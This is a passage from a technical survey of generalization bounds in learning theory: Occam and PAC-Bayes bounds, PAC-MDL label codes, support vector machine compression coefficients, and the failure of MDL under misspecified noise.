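In the running example every table has weight 2^(−20), and the square root is 9.2 percentage points. A table with 10 errors on the 1,000 examples has an error bound of 10.2%.

The weights have a moderate effect on the bound. If the designer had expected this table to be useful and given it an 8-bit codeword, the bound would be 7.5%. With a 40-bit codeword it would be 13.4%. In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (2003), McAllester advises giving high weight to classifiers that seem likely to fit. If all the high-weight classifiers fit badly, the bound is loose but still valid.

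Andrew Barron proved a similar result in 1991. As McAllester describes it, Barron's theorem bounds the expected test error of the classifier that minimises a sum like the one above, but the bound depends on the unknown test errors of all the classifiers. McAllester's bound uses only what the learner can observe, so an algorithm can output a classifier together with a guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm searched only some of the classifiers and missed the best one.

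### From priors to description languages

The standard textbook version uses the codeword lengths ℓ(c) instead of weights. It comes from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, who derive it from structural risk minimisation by treating each classifier as a set of its own:

R(c) ≤ R̂(c) + √((ℓ(c) + ln 2/δ) / (2m)).

The textbook replaces the ℓ(c) ln 2 above with the larger ℓ(c) for simplicity, and 1/δ with 2/δ because its theorem limits deviations in both directions. For the table with 10 errors, these changes give 11.9% instead of 10.2%.

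Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "minimum description length" for the rule of choosing the classifier with the lowest value of this bound. This differs from choosing the classifier with the shortest total message. Near the running example, removing one training error lowers the first form of the additive bound as much as shortening the description by about half a bit, while in Vapnik's message each error adds about 6 bits.

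For any classifier c in the code, the rule also selects a classifier whose test error is at most R(c) + ε once m reaches 2(ℓ(c) ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε². With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 3,500 examples when c is 20 bits long and 14,600 when it is 100 bits long. One sample size may not be enough for every c, and *Understanding Machine Learning* calls this weaker guarantee nonuniform learnability.

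The textbook uses C++ as its example of a description language, and a classifier's codeword is its source code compressed with gzip. If the compressed file is one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, reducing the square-root term to 10 percentage points requires about 284,000 examples.

Langford and Avrim Blum proposed encoding a classifier as a record of the choices its learning algorithm makes as it runs, such as "second option, third option, first option". If the algorithm makes ten choices among 30 options each, the record takes 49 bits, and anyone who knows the algorithm can rebuild the classifier from it. The options at each step must be determined by the earlier choices and not by the data. Langford computed such bounds for decision trees trained on all the data in a set of public benchmark problems, and compared them with bounds from holding out 20% of the examples. The code-based bounds were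 never vacuous, and they were tighter than the holdout bounds on some of the smaller datasets.

### Kolmogorov complexity as the code length

As in the Occam bound, the code length can be the Kolmogorov complexity K(c). Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, put the corresponding prior, 2^(−K(c)), into the additive bound:

R(c) ≤ R̂(c) + √((K(c) ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / (2m)).

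They also divide the weights by their sum to make them add up to 1. Since the sum is at most 1, this can only raise the weights, and the bound also holds without the division.

The derivation does not require computing the prior, so it holds even though K(c) is uncomputable. As before, the length of any program that outputs c can replace K(c), but the bound is then looser.

The universal prior also lets the learner use a shorter program found after seeing the data, because it already assigns a weight to every program in the language. Only the language must be chosen before seeing the data. For example, a 100-bit program for a classifier with no training errors gives a bound of 19.0% at m = 1,000. If the learner later finds a 50-bit program for the same classifier, the bound drops to 13.7%.

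Other choices add bits to the description. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tried several training settings for each network and kept the one with the best bound, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. A choice among eight combinations adds 3 bits, which raises the bound by 0.3 percentage points for a 100-bit classifier at m = 1,000.

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of options, so it stays small even for very large searches. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million trained models using 20,000 held-out examples. Each model has weight 10^(−8). At 99% confidence, the additive bound puts the chosen model's test error at most 2.4 points above its error on the held-out examples. They give 3.4 points, which is the result without the 2 in the denominator.

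### Sharper bounds for small errors

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound whatever the classifier's test error, but the number of errors varies much less for an accurate classifier. On 1,000 examples, a classifier with a test error of 50% makes 500 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 16, while one with a test error of 1% makes 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The probability that a classifier with a test error of 10% makes only 10 errors is therefore much smaller than Hoeffding's bound.

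Langford avoids this loss by using the binomial distribution itself. His bound for a classifier c with k training errors is the largest test error R at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ × P(c). For the weather rule with 38 errors in 100 days, the upper limit was 47% when the days were a test set. If they were training data and the rule had a prior weight of 0.1, the limit would rise to 51%, and the square-root formula would give 54%.

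The binomial calculation needs a computer, but there is a formula that comes close. It uses the relative entropy between two coins,

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which measures how poorly a coin with error probability p explains a sequence in which a fraction q of flips came up "error". For any positive λ, having k or fewer errors is the same event as e^(−λ × errors) being at least e^(−λk). By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. Here the average is (Re^(−λ) + 1 − R)^m, because the examples are independent. Choosing the λ that makes the ratio smallest gives e^(−m × kl(k/m‖R)). Setting this equal to δ × P(c) shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier whose test error exceeds its training error satisfies

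kl(R̂(c)‖R(c)) ≤ (ln 1/P(c) + ln 1/δ) / m.

Solving this numerically for the largest possible R gives 4.0% for the table with 10 errors, compared with 3.8% from the exact binomial calculation and 10.2% from the square-root bound. The square-root bound follows from the relative-entropy bound by replacing kl(q‖p) with 2(p − q)², which is never larger. The two expressions are almost equal near 50%, but for small error rates the replacement makes the bound much looser.

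The difference is greatest for classifiers that make no training errors. Then kl(0‖R) is −ln(1 − R), and the formula becomes the unrounded Occam bound, which is 1.7% in the running example, compared with 9.2% for the square-root bound. Reaching a bound of 1% would take about 1,700 examples with the relative-entropy bound and 84,000 with the square-root bound.

Langford's construction with independent classifiers works for any number of training errors, so no bound that uses only m, k, δ and the classifier's weight can be much tighter than the exact binomial bound.

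### Distributions over classifiers

These bounds don't work for classifiers with continuous parameters. In the earlier example of a threshold between 0 and 1, a prior spread evenly over all thresholds gives each one zero weight, so ln 1/P(c) is infinite.

PAC-Bayes bounds get around this by covering a distribution Q over classifiers. To label a new input, one draws a classifier at random from Q and uses its answer. The training error R̂(Q) and the test error R(Q) are averages over the draw. Alquier (2021) traces these bounds to John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and to McAllester the year after. McAllester gives the theorem in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

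R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln 1/δ + ln m + 2) / (2m − 1)).

The complexity term KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q(c)/P(c)) over c drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior P and grows as Q concentrates on classifiers that P gave little weight. The learner may choose Q after seeing the data.

If Q puts all its weight on one classifier c, KL(Q‖P) is ln 1/P(c), and the formula differs from the additive bound only in the extra ln m + 2 and the 2m − 1. For the table with 10 errors, these differences raise the bound from 10.2% to 12.4%.

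Lotfi and colleagues explain the divergence as a code length with some bits returned. Suppose 32,768 (2^15) of the tables in the code book make ten errors each. Naming one takes 20 bits, but the sender can choose any of them and use that choice to send a separate 15-bit message. The classifier's net code length is therefore 5 bits. With Q uniform over these tables, KL(Q‖P) is exactly 5 × ln 2, and McAllester's bound is 9.8%. With fewer than about 7,500 equally good tables, the returned bits would not offset the extra terms in McAllester's bound, and the plain additive bound would be lower.

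Decision trees are McAllester's example of a class with this many interchangeable classifiers. A large tree can be pruned in exponentially many ways, and many of the pruned trees may have similar training errors. McAllester also worked out which Q gives the lowest bound. For a finite class, this Q weights each classifier in proportion to P(c) × e^(−βR̂(c)) for some β, which gives more weight to classifiers with low training error without discarding the rest. A simpler Q, which is nearly as good, is the prior restricted to classifiers whose training errors fall within a window of width 1/m.

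Langford gives a tighter version that uses relative entropy:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln((m + 1)/δ)) / m.

The proof defines a classifier's surprise as the reciprocal of the probability that it would make exactly the number of errors it made. Before the data are seen, the expected surprise is m + 1 for every classifier, because there are m + 1 possible error counts and each contributes its probability times the reciprocal of its probability, which is 1. By Markov's inequality, the surprise averaged over the prior is at most (m + 1)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For any Q, the average of ln(surprise) under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the prior's average surprise. The Chernoff bound shows that this average under Q is also at least m × kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)). The theorem holds for every Q at once because the data enter the probability statement only through the prior's average.

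This generality adds a term of ln(m + 1), which is 6.9 at m = 1,000. For a single table with 10 errors, it raises the bound from 4.0% to 4.9%. In *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, Maurer halved the logarithmic term, which lowers the bound to about 4.5%.

For the threshold classifier, suppose that some threshold fits all 1,000 examples and that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gap between inputs that contains this threshold is typically about 0.002 wide, and every threshold in the gap fits the data. With Q spread evenly over the gap, KL(Q‖P) is ln 500, or 9 bits, and the bound is 1.6%. If all the inputs lie between 0.5000 and 0.5005, the gap is about a millionth wide. The divergence rises to 20 bits, but the bound rises only to 2.3%. A code book of 1,024 evenly spaced thresholds failed completely in this case. The precision doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because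 the width of Q depends on the data.

The same idea applies to high-dimensional linear classifiers, for which Vapnik could not see how to build a code book. Langford's prior draws each coefficient independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Q is the same distribution shifted by μ in the direction of the trained classifier. The divergence of Q from the prior is μ²/2, regardless of the number of dimensions.

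A larger μ makes random draws agree more often with the trained classifier. How often they agree on an input depends on its margin, which is the cosine of the angle between the coefficients and the input, taken as negative if the classifier mislabels the input. If every training example had a margin of 0.5, μ = 6 would give an average training error of 0.13%, a divergence of 18 (26 bits) and a bound of 3.3%.

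All these guarantees apply to the randomised classifier, not to the trained one at its centre. Langford notes that increasing μ can make the two very unlikely to disagree, but it also increases the divergence. McAllester expected a majority vote over Q to do better than a random draw, but in 2003 he listed proving a better guarantee as an open problem.

### Comparison with the compression coefficient

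The table below gives the bounds for the same code book of 2^20 tables, with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. Vapnik derived his theorem from the bound labelled "Finite-class".

| Training errors | Compression coefficient | Additive, square root | Finite-class | Additive, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 9.2% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 15.3% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 31.2% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.2% |
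| 60 | 49.8% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| 100 | 69.6% | 19.2% | 17.7% | 16.4% |
| 300 | over 100% | 39.2% | 41.9% | 38.8% |

In Vapnik's bound, each bit of the message adds 0.14 percentage points at m = 1,000, whether it helps to name the table or to locate an error. Ten errors take 86 bits, so each adds about 1.2 points. In the square-root bound, each error adds only 0.1 points, through the training error.

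The bits that describe the classifier, however, add more to the square-root bound than to Vapnik's. The 20-bit table number raises the square-root bound by 5.3 percentage points and Vapnik's by 2.8. The compression coefficient therefore gives the lower bound when there are very few errors. With four errors it gives 8.9% and the square-root bound gives 9.6%. With five, they give 10.1% and 9.7%.

More data widens the gap. If the training error stays at 1% while the sample grows to 100,000 examples, the square-root bound falls to 1.9% and the relative-entropy bound to 1.2%, because the 20 bits are spread over many more examples. The coefficient bound is still 11.2%, already close to its lower limit for a training error of 1%.

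The coefficient has an advantage near zero errors because Hoeffding's inequality is weak there, and the relative-entropy bound removes that advantage. The relative-entropy bound is the lowest in every row, which does not depend on the numbers chosen. The relative entropy kl(R̂‖R) is never less than 2(R − R̂)², which leads to the square-root bound, and never less than (R − R̂)²/(2R), which leads to the finite-class bound and from there to Vapnik's theorem. Knowing the number of errors and the length of the classifier's description separately therefore gives a tighter bound than knowing only K(T).

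Compressing the labels still matters, even though the additive bound doesn't encode the errors. The relative entropy kl(R̂‖½) equals ln 2 × (1 − H(R̂)), where H is the binary entropy. Putting R = ½ into the relative-entropy bound shows that it is below 50% exactly when

ℓ(c) + m × H(R̂) + log₂ 1/δ < m.

The first two terms are the length of a message that specifies the classifier and then corrects its errors at H(R̂) bits per label, close to what Vapnik's code uses. So the condition for classifiers without training errors also applies to those with errors, and the message must be more than log₂ 1/δ bits shorter than the list of labels. A table with 300 errors has a message of about 901 bits, far more than the 356 that Vapnik's theorem allows for 1,000 labels. This message is only about a tenth shorter than the list of labels, but the bound on test error is 38.8%.

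## 2003–2004: codes for the labels, and tests on support vector machines

Vapnik's theorem requires a finite set of classifiers fixed before the data arrive, and practical codes rarely meet that condition. In the threshold example, the designer needed to see where the inputs lay, which Vapnik's proof doesn't allow, even though the code only has to compress the labels. Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, got around this by having the sender transmit the labels of both the training inputs and a set of test inputs in one message.

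### Coding the labels of a pool

Suppose m training examples and n test examples come independently from the same distribution. The receiver has only a list of all m + n inputs, in an order that doesn't reveal which belong to the training set. The sender has the same list and the training labels, but not the test labels. The sender transmits a string σ of ℓ(σ) bits, which the receiver uses to label every input on the list. The strings form a prefix code, which the sender and receiver may design after seeing the list.

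The proof depends on a random split of the pool into m training and n test examples. Because the examples are independent, every such split is equally likely. If the pool, its true labels and one string σ are fixed, then the number of errors that σ makes on the whole pool is also fixed, and only the number that fall in the test set is random.

Banerjee and Langford, in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, picture this as drawing balls from a bucket. The bucket holds m red balls for the training examples and n blue balls for the test examples, and each error draws one ball without replacement. If there are a + b errors, the probability that at least b of them are blue is

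Bucket(m, n, a, b) = Σ C(n, t) × C(m, a + b − t) / C(m + n, a + b), summed over t from b to a + b.

As in the weighted Occam bound, each string σ gets the share δ × 2^(−ℓ(σ)) of the tolerated failure probability. A split is a failure for σ if it puts so many of σ's errors in the test set that Bucket is smaller than this share. For a fixed total number of errors, the failures are all the splits with at least a certain number of test errors, so their combined probability is below the share. By Kraft's inequality, the shares of all the strings add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every σ that makes a training errors makes at most b_max test errors, where b_max is the largest b for which Bucket(m, n, a, b) is at least δ × 2^(−ℓ(σ)).

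An earlier version of this argument dates from 1982, when Vapnik used the same distribution of errors over splits to bound errors on a given test set. Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir (2004) point this out in *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms*, where transduction means labelling a given set of inputs without looking for a general rule. Vapnik's version gave every classifier equal weight, and they credit Blum and Langford with the extension to unequal weights.

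If σ makes no training errors, the formula becomes very simple. Bucket(m, n, 0, b) is the probability that all b errors fall in the test set. When the two sets have the same size, each error has at most an even chance of doing so, given that the previous ones did, so the probability is at most 2^(−b). With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of errors on the m test examples is therefore at most

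(ℓ(σ) + log₂ 1/δ) / m.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, state the corollary in this form. Von Luxburg and colleagues print a natural logarithm instead of log₂, which makes the bound slightly too small. At δ = 0.05 the difference is 1.3 bits.

### What the new bound gains

Each bit of the message now adds 1/m to the bound, compared with 2 ln 2/m, or about 1.39/m, in Vapnik's theorem. For a perfect table in the running example, with 1,000 test examples as well, the bound is 2.4%, compared with Vapnik's 3.4%. The Occam bound is still lower, 1.7%, because it limits the long-run error rate, and the error rate on 1,000 particular examples can be higher by chance. With 10,000 test examples, the exact calculation gives 1.75%.

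If a table makes 10 training errors, the sender can transmit only its 20-bit number and leave the errors uncorrected. The exact formula then allows at most 50 errors on 1,000 test examples, or 5.0%. The sender can instead add a list of corrections, as in Vapnik's message. The training labels are then all correct and the corollary applies, but the message grows to about 116 bits and the bound rises to 12.0%. The corrections take slightly more bits than before because they refer to positions on a list of 2,000 inputs. Correcting the errors is a poor use of bits here too, though 12.0% is still better than Vapnik's 15.3%.

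The larger gain is that the code can depend on the inputs. The same threshold classifiers, which assign label 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, can label a list of 2,000 inputs in at most 2,001 ways, so an 11-bit codeword is enough to identify any labelling. If some threshold fits all the training labels, the bound is 1.5%. The bound is the same whether the inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1 or crowd between 0.5000 and 0.5005, where the code book of evenly spaced thresholds failed.

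The same reasoning gives a bound based on VC dimension, which Blum and Langford present as one of several known results that fit their game. By a standard counting result, a class with VC dimension d can label the pool in at most (e(m + n)/d)^d ways, where e ≈ 2.718. For d = 20 and 2,000 inputs, specifying one labelling takes 162 bits, and the bound for a classifier without training errors is 16.6%. Vapnik's VC formula gave 46.6% for the same case.

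The code may depend on the pooled inputs, but not on which of them are training inputs. Otherwise, a one-bit codeword could mean "label every training input 1 and every test input 0". If all true labels are 1, this codeword makes no training errors and gets every test example wrong, but the corollary would bound the error at 0.5%.

The other restriction is that the theorem bounds the error on a finite test set, not the test error R. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, name this as a limitation of their own use of the bound for neural networks. In simple cases the theorem still gives a bound on R. A threshold chosen from the training data alone makes at least nR errors, rounded down, on n fresh examples with probability at least one half. So whenever R is well above the bound, the bound on the test set fails at least half the time. Since that bound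 fails with probability at most δ overall, R is well above it with probability at most 2δ. Halving δ to allow for this adds one bit, and rounding adds one more error. With 95% confidence, R is then at most 1.7%.

Banerjee and Langford showed in 2004 that the bound can be far from vacuous on real data. They took about 3,000 messages from three internet discussion groups, on atheism, baseball and space, and used half of them for training. A clustering algorithm sorted all the messages into three clusters without seeing any labels, and each cluster then received the most common label among its training messages. Specifying one of three labels for each of three clusters takes 4.8 bits. The best of ten runs with different random starting points had an error bound of 4.93% at 90% confidence. Always guessing the same group would be wrong two times in three. Accounting for the choice among ten runs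 added 3.3 bits and raised the bound to 5.46%. On three groups that all discussed computing, the best bound was 31%.

### Margins and support vectors

Von Luxburg and colleagues tested whether such codes are useful in practice by trying them on support vector machines. A linear classifier labels an input by which side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) it lies on. If one hyperplane separates the two classes of training inputs, many others usually do too. A support vector machine chooses the one with the largest distance to the nearest training inputs. This distance, ρ, is the margin. It is a length, whereas Langford's margin was the cosine of an angle.

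The training inputs at exactly this distance are the support vectors. Removing all the other training inputs and training again gives the same hyperplane. Real data often can't be separated, or can be separated only with a very narrow margin. A soft-margin machine therefore lets some inputs lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the hyperplane, but penalises them according to a parameter that the user sets. Those inputs also count as support vectors.

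Support vector machines can also produce curved boundaries by using kernels. A kernel is a function of two inputs that gives their inner product after a mapping into another space, the feature space, without carrying out the mapping. A hyperplane in the feature space may correspond to a complicated curve in the original input space. The hyperplane can be written down even if the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, because its normal vector always lies in the span of the m mapped training inputs, which has at most m dimensions.

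### Coding a direction

The codes assume that the hyperplane passes through the origin, so the sender only has to describe its direction. Let ω be the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, and suppose that every training input lies within a distance r of the origin and at least ρ from the hyperplane. Replacing ω by another unit vector v that differs from it by less than ρ/r changes each input's signed distance to the hyperplane by less than ρ, so v gives every input the same label as ω. The sender can therefore round the direction more coarsely when the margin is wide.

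The sender needs a code book of directions dense enough that one of them is always close to ω. If q = r/ρ is the radius divided by the margin, a code book in D dimensions needs at least q^(D−1) directions, and 2⌈πq⌉^(D−1) are always enough. When q = 10, 64 directions (6 bits) are enough in two dimensions, and 496 bits are enough in 100 dimensions. Halving the margin adds about one bit per dimension.

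The number of directions, N, depends on the margin, which the receiver doesn't know. The sender therefore has to transmit both N and the position of the chosen direction in the code book. Writing N so that the receiver can tell where it ends takes slightly more than log₂ N bits, and the position takes another log₂ N, so describing the direction takes a little over 2 log₂ N bits.

The sender then transmits corrections. Some training inputs may lie so close to the hyperplane that rounding could change their labels. The sender lists these u inputs with their labels, and also lists the w misclassified inputs that lie farther away. Von Luxburg and colleagues calculate that the corrections take (u + w + 2) log₂ m + u bits in total.

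This simple code can't compress the labels if D is set to m, as they do. When the machine separates the data, the margin is at most the radius, so ⌈πq⌉ is at least 4 and every dimension but one takes at least 2 bits. Sending N doubles the total, so the message uses at least 4m − 2 bits to convey m labels.

A better code takes account of the shape of the data. In the feature space, the training inputs usually form a cloud that is long in a few directions and thin in all the others. The kernel matrix, a table of the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs, has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on that describe this shape, because all the inputs lie inside an ellipsoid with half-axes √λ₁, √λ₂ and so on. Covering the ellipsoid takes at most

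N = ⌈2√λ₁/ρ⌉ × ⌈2√λ₂/ρ⌉ × …

directions. An axis whose half-length is at most half the margin contributes a factor of 1 and costs nothing. Suppose 100 inputs all lie at a distance of 10 margins from the origin, and the half-axes are 90, 40, 15 and 8 margins long, with the rest below half a margin. Then N is about 7 million and log₂ N is 23 bits, compared with 496 for the sphere.

The sender can shrink the space further by first identifying the support vectors, because the solution lies in their span. A fourth code also drops the thinnest directions in that span, as long as ω moves by less than the margin. The last code sends the support vectors with their labels instead of the direction, and the receiver trains a machine on them. This code describes the classifier by a few of its training examples. The table gives the message lengths for s support vectors. Dividing them by m gives the compression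 coefficients.

| Code | Directions in the code book | Message length in bits, apart from the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 2⌈πq⌉^(m−1) | (u + w + 2) log₂ m + u |
| Ellipsoid | product over all eigenvalues | (u + w + 2) log₂ m + u |
| Ellipsoid, span of the support vectors | product over s eigenvalues | (u + w + s + 3) log₂ m + u |
| Ellipsoid, thin directions dropped | product over fewer than s eigenvalues, or all s | (u + w + s + 4) log₂ m + u |
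| Support vectors only | none | (s + w + 2) log₂ m + s |

The coefficients thus consist of quantities that learning theorists already used to bound the error of support vector machines. Von Luxburg and colleagues attribute the resemblance to similar ways of comparing classifiers. The code treats two directions as equivalent if they give the training inputs the same labels, and classical bounds based on the number of balls needed to cover a class use a similar distance between classifiers.

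They justify the codes by the PAC-MDL corollary, which allows codes that depend on the data. But their receiver knows the training inputs, while Blum and Langford's receiver knows only the pool of 2m inputs. A guarantee would require building the codes on the pool. Naming a support vector among 2m inputs instead of m takes one more bit, but the sphere would have up to twice as many dimensions, which roughly doubles the length of its code.

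### Choosing parameters with the coefficients

Von Luxburg and colleagues used the coefficients to choose the settings of support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel, which is common and treats nearby inputs as similar. The settings were the kernel's width and the penalty parameter. A very narrow width lets the machine fit almost any labels, and a very wide one makes the boundary almost straight. They trained a machine and computed the coefficients for each combination of settings on a grid. They then picked the settings with the smallest coefficient.

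They did this on 16 benchmark data sets of 215 to 9,298 examples, including medical records, handwritten digits and artificial problems. They split each data set into training sets of 100 examples and measured the test error on the remaining examples. Training sets of 500 gave comparable results.

When only the width had to be chosen, the three ellipsoid codes did better on nearly all data sets than the sphere code and the code that uses only support vectors. This is probably because those two each use one kind of information, either the margin or the number of support vectors. Dropping thin directions made almost no difference, because describing the projection added about as much to the code length as the shorter description of the direction saved.

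In a harder test, they chose both settings at once and compared two ellipsoid codes with six rival criteria:

- The radius-margin bound uses q² and the training error, and a rescaled version also takes the shape of the data into account.
- The trace bound uses the sum of the eigenvalues.
- The compression scheme bound uses the number of support vectors, and the sparse margin bound combines it with the margin.
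- The span bound estimates how often the machine would mislabel a training example left out of training. It does not measure the size of a class of classifiers or the length of a code.

For each data set, von Luxburg and colleagues give the lowest test error that any settings achieved, and how much higher the error was with the settings each criterion chose. The lowest errors ranged from 2.1% to 33.9%. The table shows each criterion's average and largest excess across the 16 data sets, in percentage points.

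| Criterion | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Span bound | 3.1 | 20.9 |
| Ellipsoid code | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Ellipsoid code, span of the support vectors | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Trace bound | 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Compression scheme bound | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Rescaled radius-margin bound | 10.7 | 27.8 |
| Sparse margin bound | 11.2 | 20.2 |
| Radius-margin bound | 17.4 | 40.5 |

The ellipsoid code beat the span bound on six data sets and lost on ten. The span bound's average would be 1.9 without one bad choice on the breast cancer data. The coefficients were therefore somewhat worse than the best rival on a typical data set, but never failed as badly. An excess of 3 points is not always small. On the ringnorm data, an artificial problem, the ellipsoid code chose settings with an error of 7.5% when 2.1% was possible. The comparison doesn't include ordinary cross-validation, which most users would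 try first.

The coefficients gave no useful error guarantees. With 100 training examples and δ = 0.05, the PAC-MDL corollary gives a bound below 50% only for messages of at most 45 bits. Each misclassified example takes 6.6 bits in these codes, so five errors use most of the 45 bits before the direction is described, and sixteen take more bits than sending the 100 labels uncompressed. On the six data sets for which von Luxburg and colleagues plot the values, the two coefficients were roughly 4 to 15, so the codes used roughly 400 to 1,500 bits for the 100 labels.

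Von Luxburg and colleagues accept that the values often exceed 1, as several of the rival bounds do, because most such bounds are informative only for very large samples. To choose settings, a criterion needs only to be lowest where the test error is lowest, and adding the same amount for every setting doesn't change where that is. In their plots, only the two ellipsoid coefficients and the span bound followed the shape of the test error curve. They also found that the bits for the support vectors, for the direction and for the misclassified examples were of similar size, so no single term determined the result.

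The theorems don't explain this success, since a bound above 100% gives no reason to prefer one classifier to another. The evidence for using the coefficients to choose settings comes from the tests on these 16 data sets, with one type of kernel and small training sets.

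## 2004–2025: noisy labels and the rule of choosing the shortest code

The bounds in the earlier sections hold for every classifier in a code at once, so they apply however a learner picks one. The minimum description length (MDL) rule picks the classifier with the shortest total message, counting both the classifier's name and the corrections to its errors. The bounds can hold even when this is a poor choice. In the earlier example, MDL and structural risk minimisation disagreed over a table with 10 errors and a table with 3, but either table might have had the lower test error. *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2007), an extended version of their 2004 conference paper, describes a learning problem with noisy labels on which MDL keeps choosing a clearly inferior classifier, however much data it receives.

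### A problem on which MDL never recovers

Their MDL rule picks the classifier c that minimises ℓ(c) + log₂ C(m, k). This is the length of Vapnik's message without the few bits that encode the number of errors.

As in Langford's construction, a coin flip picks the label and each classifier predicts the value of its own input bit, but here there are infinitely many classifiers. One classifier, c₀, is good, with a test error of, say, 20%. All the others are bad, with a test error of, say, 35%. With probability 70% an example is "hard", and each bad classifier's bit is a separate coin flip. Otherwise the example is "easy", and every bad classifier gets it right.

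A bad classifier fits the whole sample if it guesses the label of every hard example correctly, each with probability 1/2. About 70,000 of 100,000 examples are hard, so any given bad classifier fits the sample with probability about 2^(−70,000). But there are infinitely many bad classifiers, and one will succeed somewhere around position 2^70,000. The code describes the classifier in position j in about log₂ j bits, so this one takes about 70,000 bits and needs no corrections. The good classifier takes only a few bits to describe, but it makes about 20,000 errors, and encoding their positions takes about 72,200 bits. MDL therefore picks the bad classifier, by a margin of about 2,000 bits that grows in proportion to the sample size.

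R* is the test error of the best classifier in the code, and R′ is that of the bad ones. Coding the labels takes about 2R′ bits per label with the lucky classifier and about H(R*) with the good one, where H is the binary entropy. MDL therefore selects the lucky one whenever R′ is below H(R*)/2. The gap between the two errors can be widest at R* = 20%, where R′ can be as high as 36%. Grünwald and Langford prove that for large m, MDL selects a bad classifier with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−2√m). They similarly prove that the error of the Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of all the classifiers, can stay near 26% when the best classifier's error is 20%.

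The trouble is that the code for the corrections spends H(R*) bits per label, which is efficient only if errors are equally likely on every input. In a variant of the problem, c₀ errs only on hard examples, which make up 70% of the data. It gets two in seven of them wrong, and no classifier can do better. A code that took this into account could correct c₀'s errors at 0.7 × H(2/7), or 0.60 bits per label, compared with 0.70 for the lucky classifier, so MDL would choose c₀. The standard code treats all inputs alike and takes 0.72 bits to correct c₀, so MDL chooses the lucky classifier. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the code corresponds to a wrong model of the noise. If one of the classifiers in the code is the true rule and the noise doesn't depend on the input, MDL does eventually find that classifier.

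Several people told Grünwald and Langford that the problem was unnatural. The two agree that nobody is likely to meet it in practice, but reply that misspecification itself is common, because people who classify real data seldom know how the noise depends on the input. A more serious objection concerns the choice of code. If the name of classifier j took 2 log₂ j bits instead of log₂ j, the limit on R′ would fall to H(R*)/4, which is below R* when R* is 20%. The argument would then work only for smaller errors, such as R* = 1%, where R′ could reach 2%. But when classifiers have no natural grouping, the MDL principle is to use names whose length grows as slowly as possible, and the theorem covers those codes.

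The failure can't persist with unlimited data if the code book is finite or has a finite VC dimension. Some MDL methods for decision trees also avoid it, because they encode the errors separately in each leaf and so let the noise rate vary with the input.

### Why this contradicts no bound

The lucky classifier makes no training errors and has a 70,000-bit name, so the Occam bound limits its test error to about 38%. Its actual test error is 35%, just below the bound. For c₀, the square-root bound is about 20.5% at δ = 0.05, so choosing the classifier with the lower bound would select c₀.

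Vapnik's bound doesn't help here, because minimising it is the same as minimising the total code length. It is also vacuous at a training error of 20%, far above the 7% limit. Even when it is informative, it can favour the worse classifier. Suppose R* is 1% and R′ is 3.5%. With enough data, the bound is about 9.7% for the lucky classifier and 11.2% for c₀, so the lucky classifier has the lower bound although it is worse. Both bounds are still valid.

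Grünwald and Langford prove that minimising the additive bound does work, for any code and any distribution of examples. They set δ to 1/m, so that the guarantee becomes more certain as the data grow. The argument goes as follows:

- With probability at least 1 − 1/m, the test error of the chosen classifier is at most its own bound.
- Its bound is at most the bound of c₀, since the rule chose the lowest.
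- The bound of c₀ is its training error plus a term that shrinks to zero. With probability at least 1 − 1/m, that training error is at most √(ln m/(2m)) above its test error.

If c₀ has a weight of 0.1 in the code, the chosen classifier's test error is at most 1.6 percentage points above R* with 100,000 examples, and 0.2 points with 10 million. The proof relies on the bound approaching the test error of any fixed classifier as the sample grows, which is true of the square-root and relative-entropy bounds but not of Vapnik's.

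Enlarging the model to include mixtures of the classifiers' predictions does not always repair MDL or Bayesian inference, as a small counterexample from Grünwald and Langford shows. On each example, one of three classifiers, picked at random, is right, and the other two give the same answer, decided by a coin flip. Each classifier therefore has a test error of one third. The mixture that encodes the labels best weights the three equally, so it predicts by majority vote. Its test error is one half, even though it compresses the labels better than any single classifier does.

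### The shortest program that fits every noisy label

Modern learning methods often fit their training data perfectly, including the noise. In *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, Manoj and Srebro (2023) studied a learner that chooses the shortest program, in a general-purpose programming language, that reproduces every training label. They call overfitting benign if the test error still approaches the best possible, catastrophic if it ends up no better than guessing, and tempered if it settles in between.

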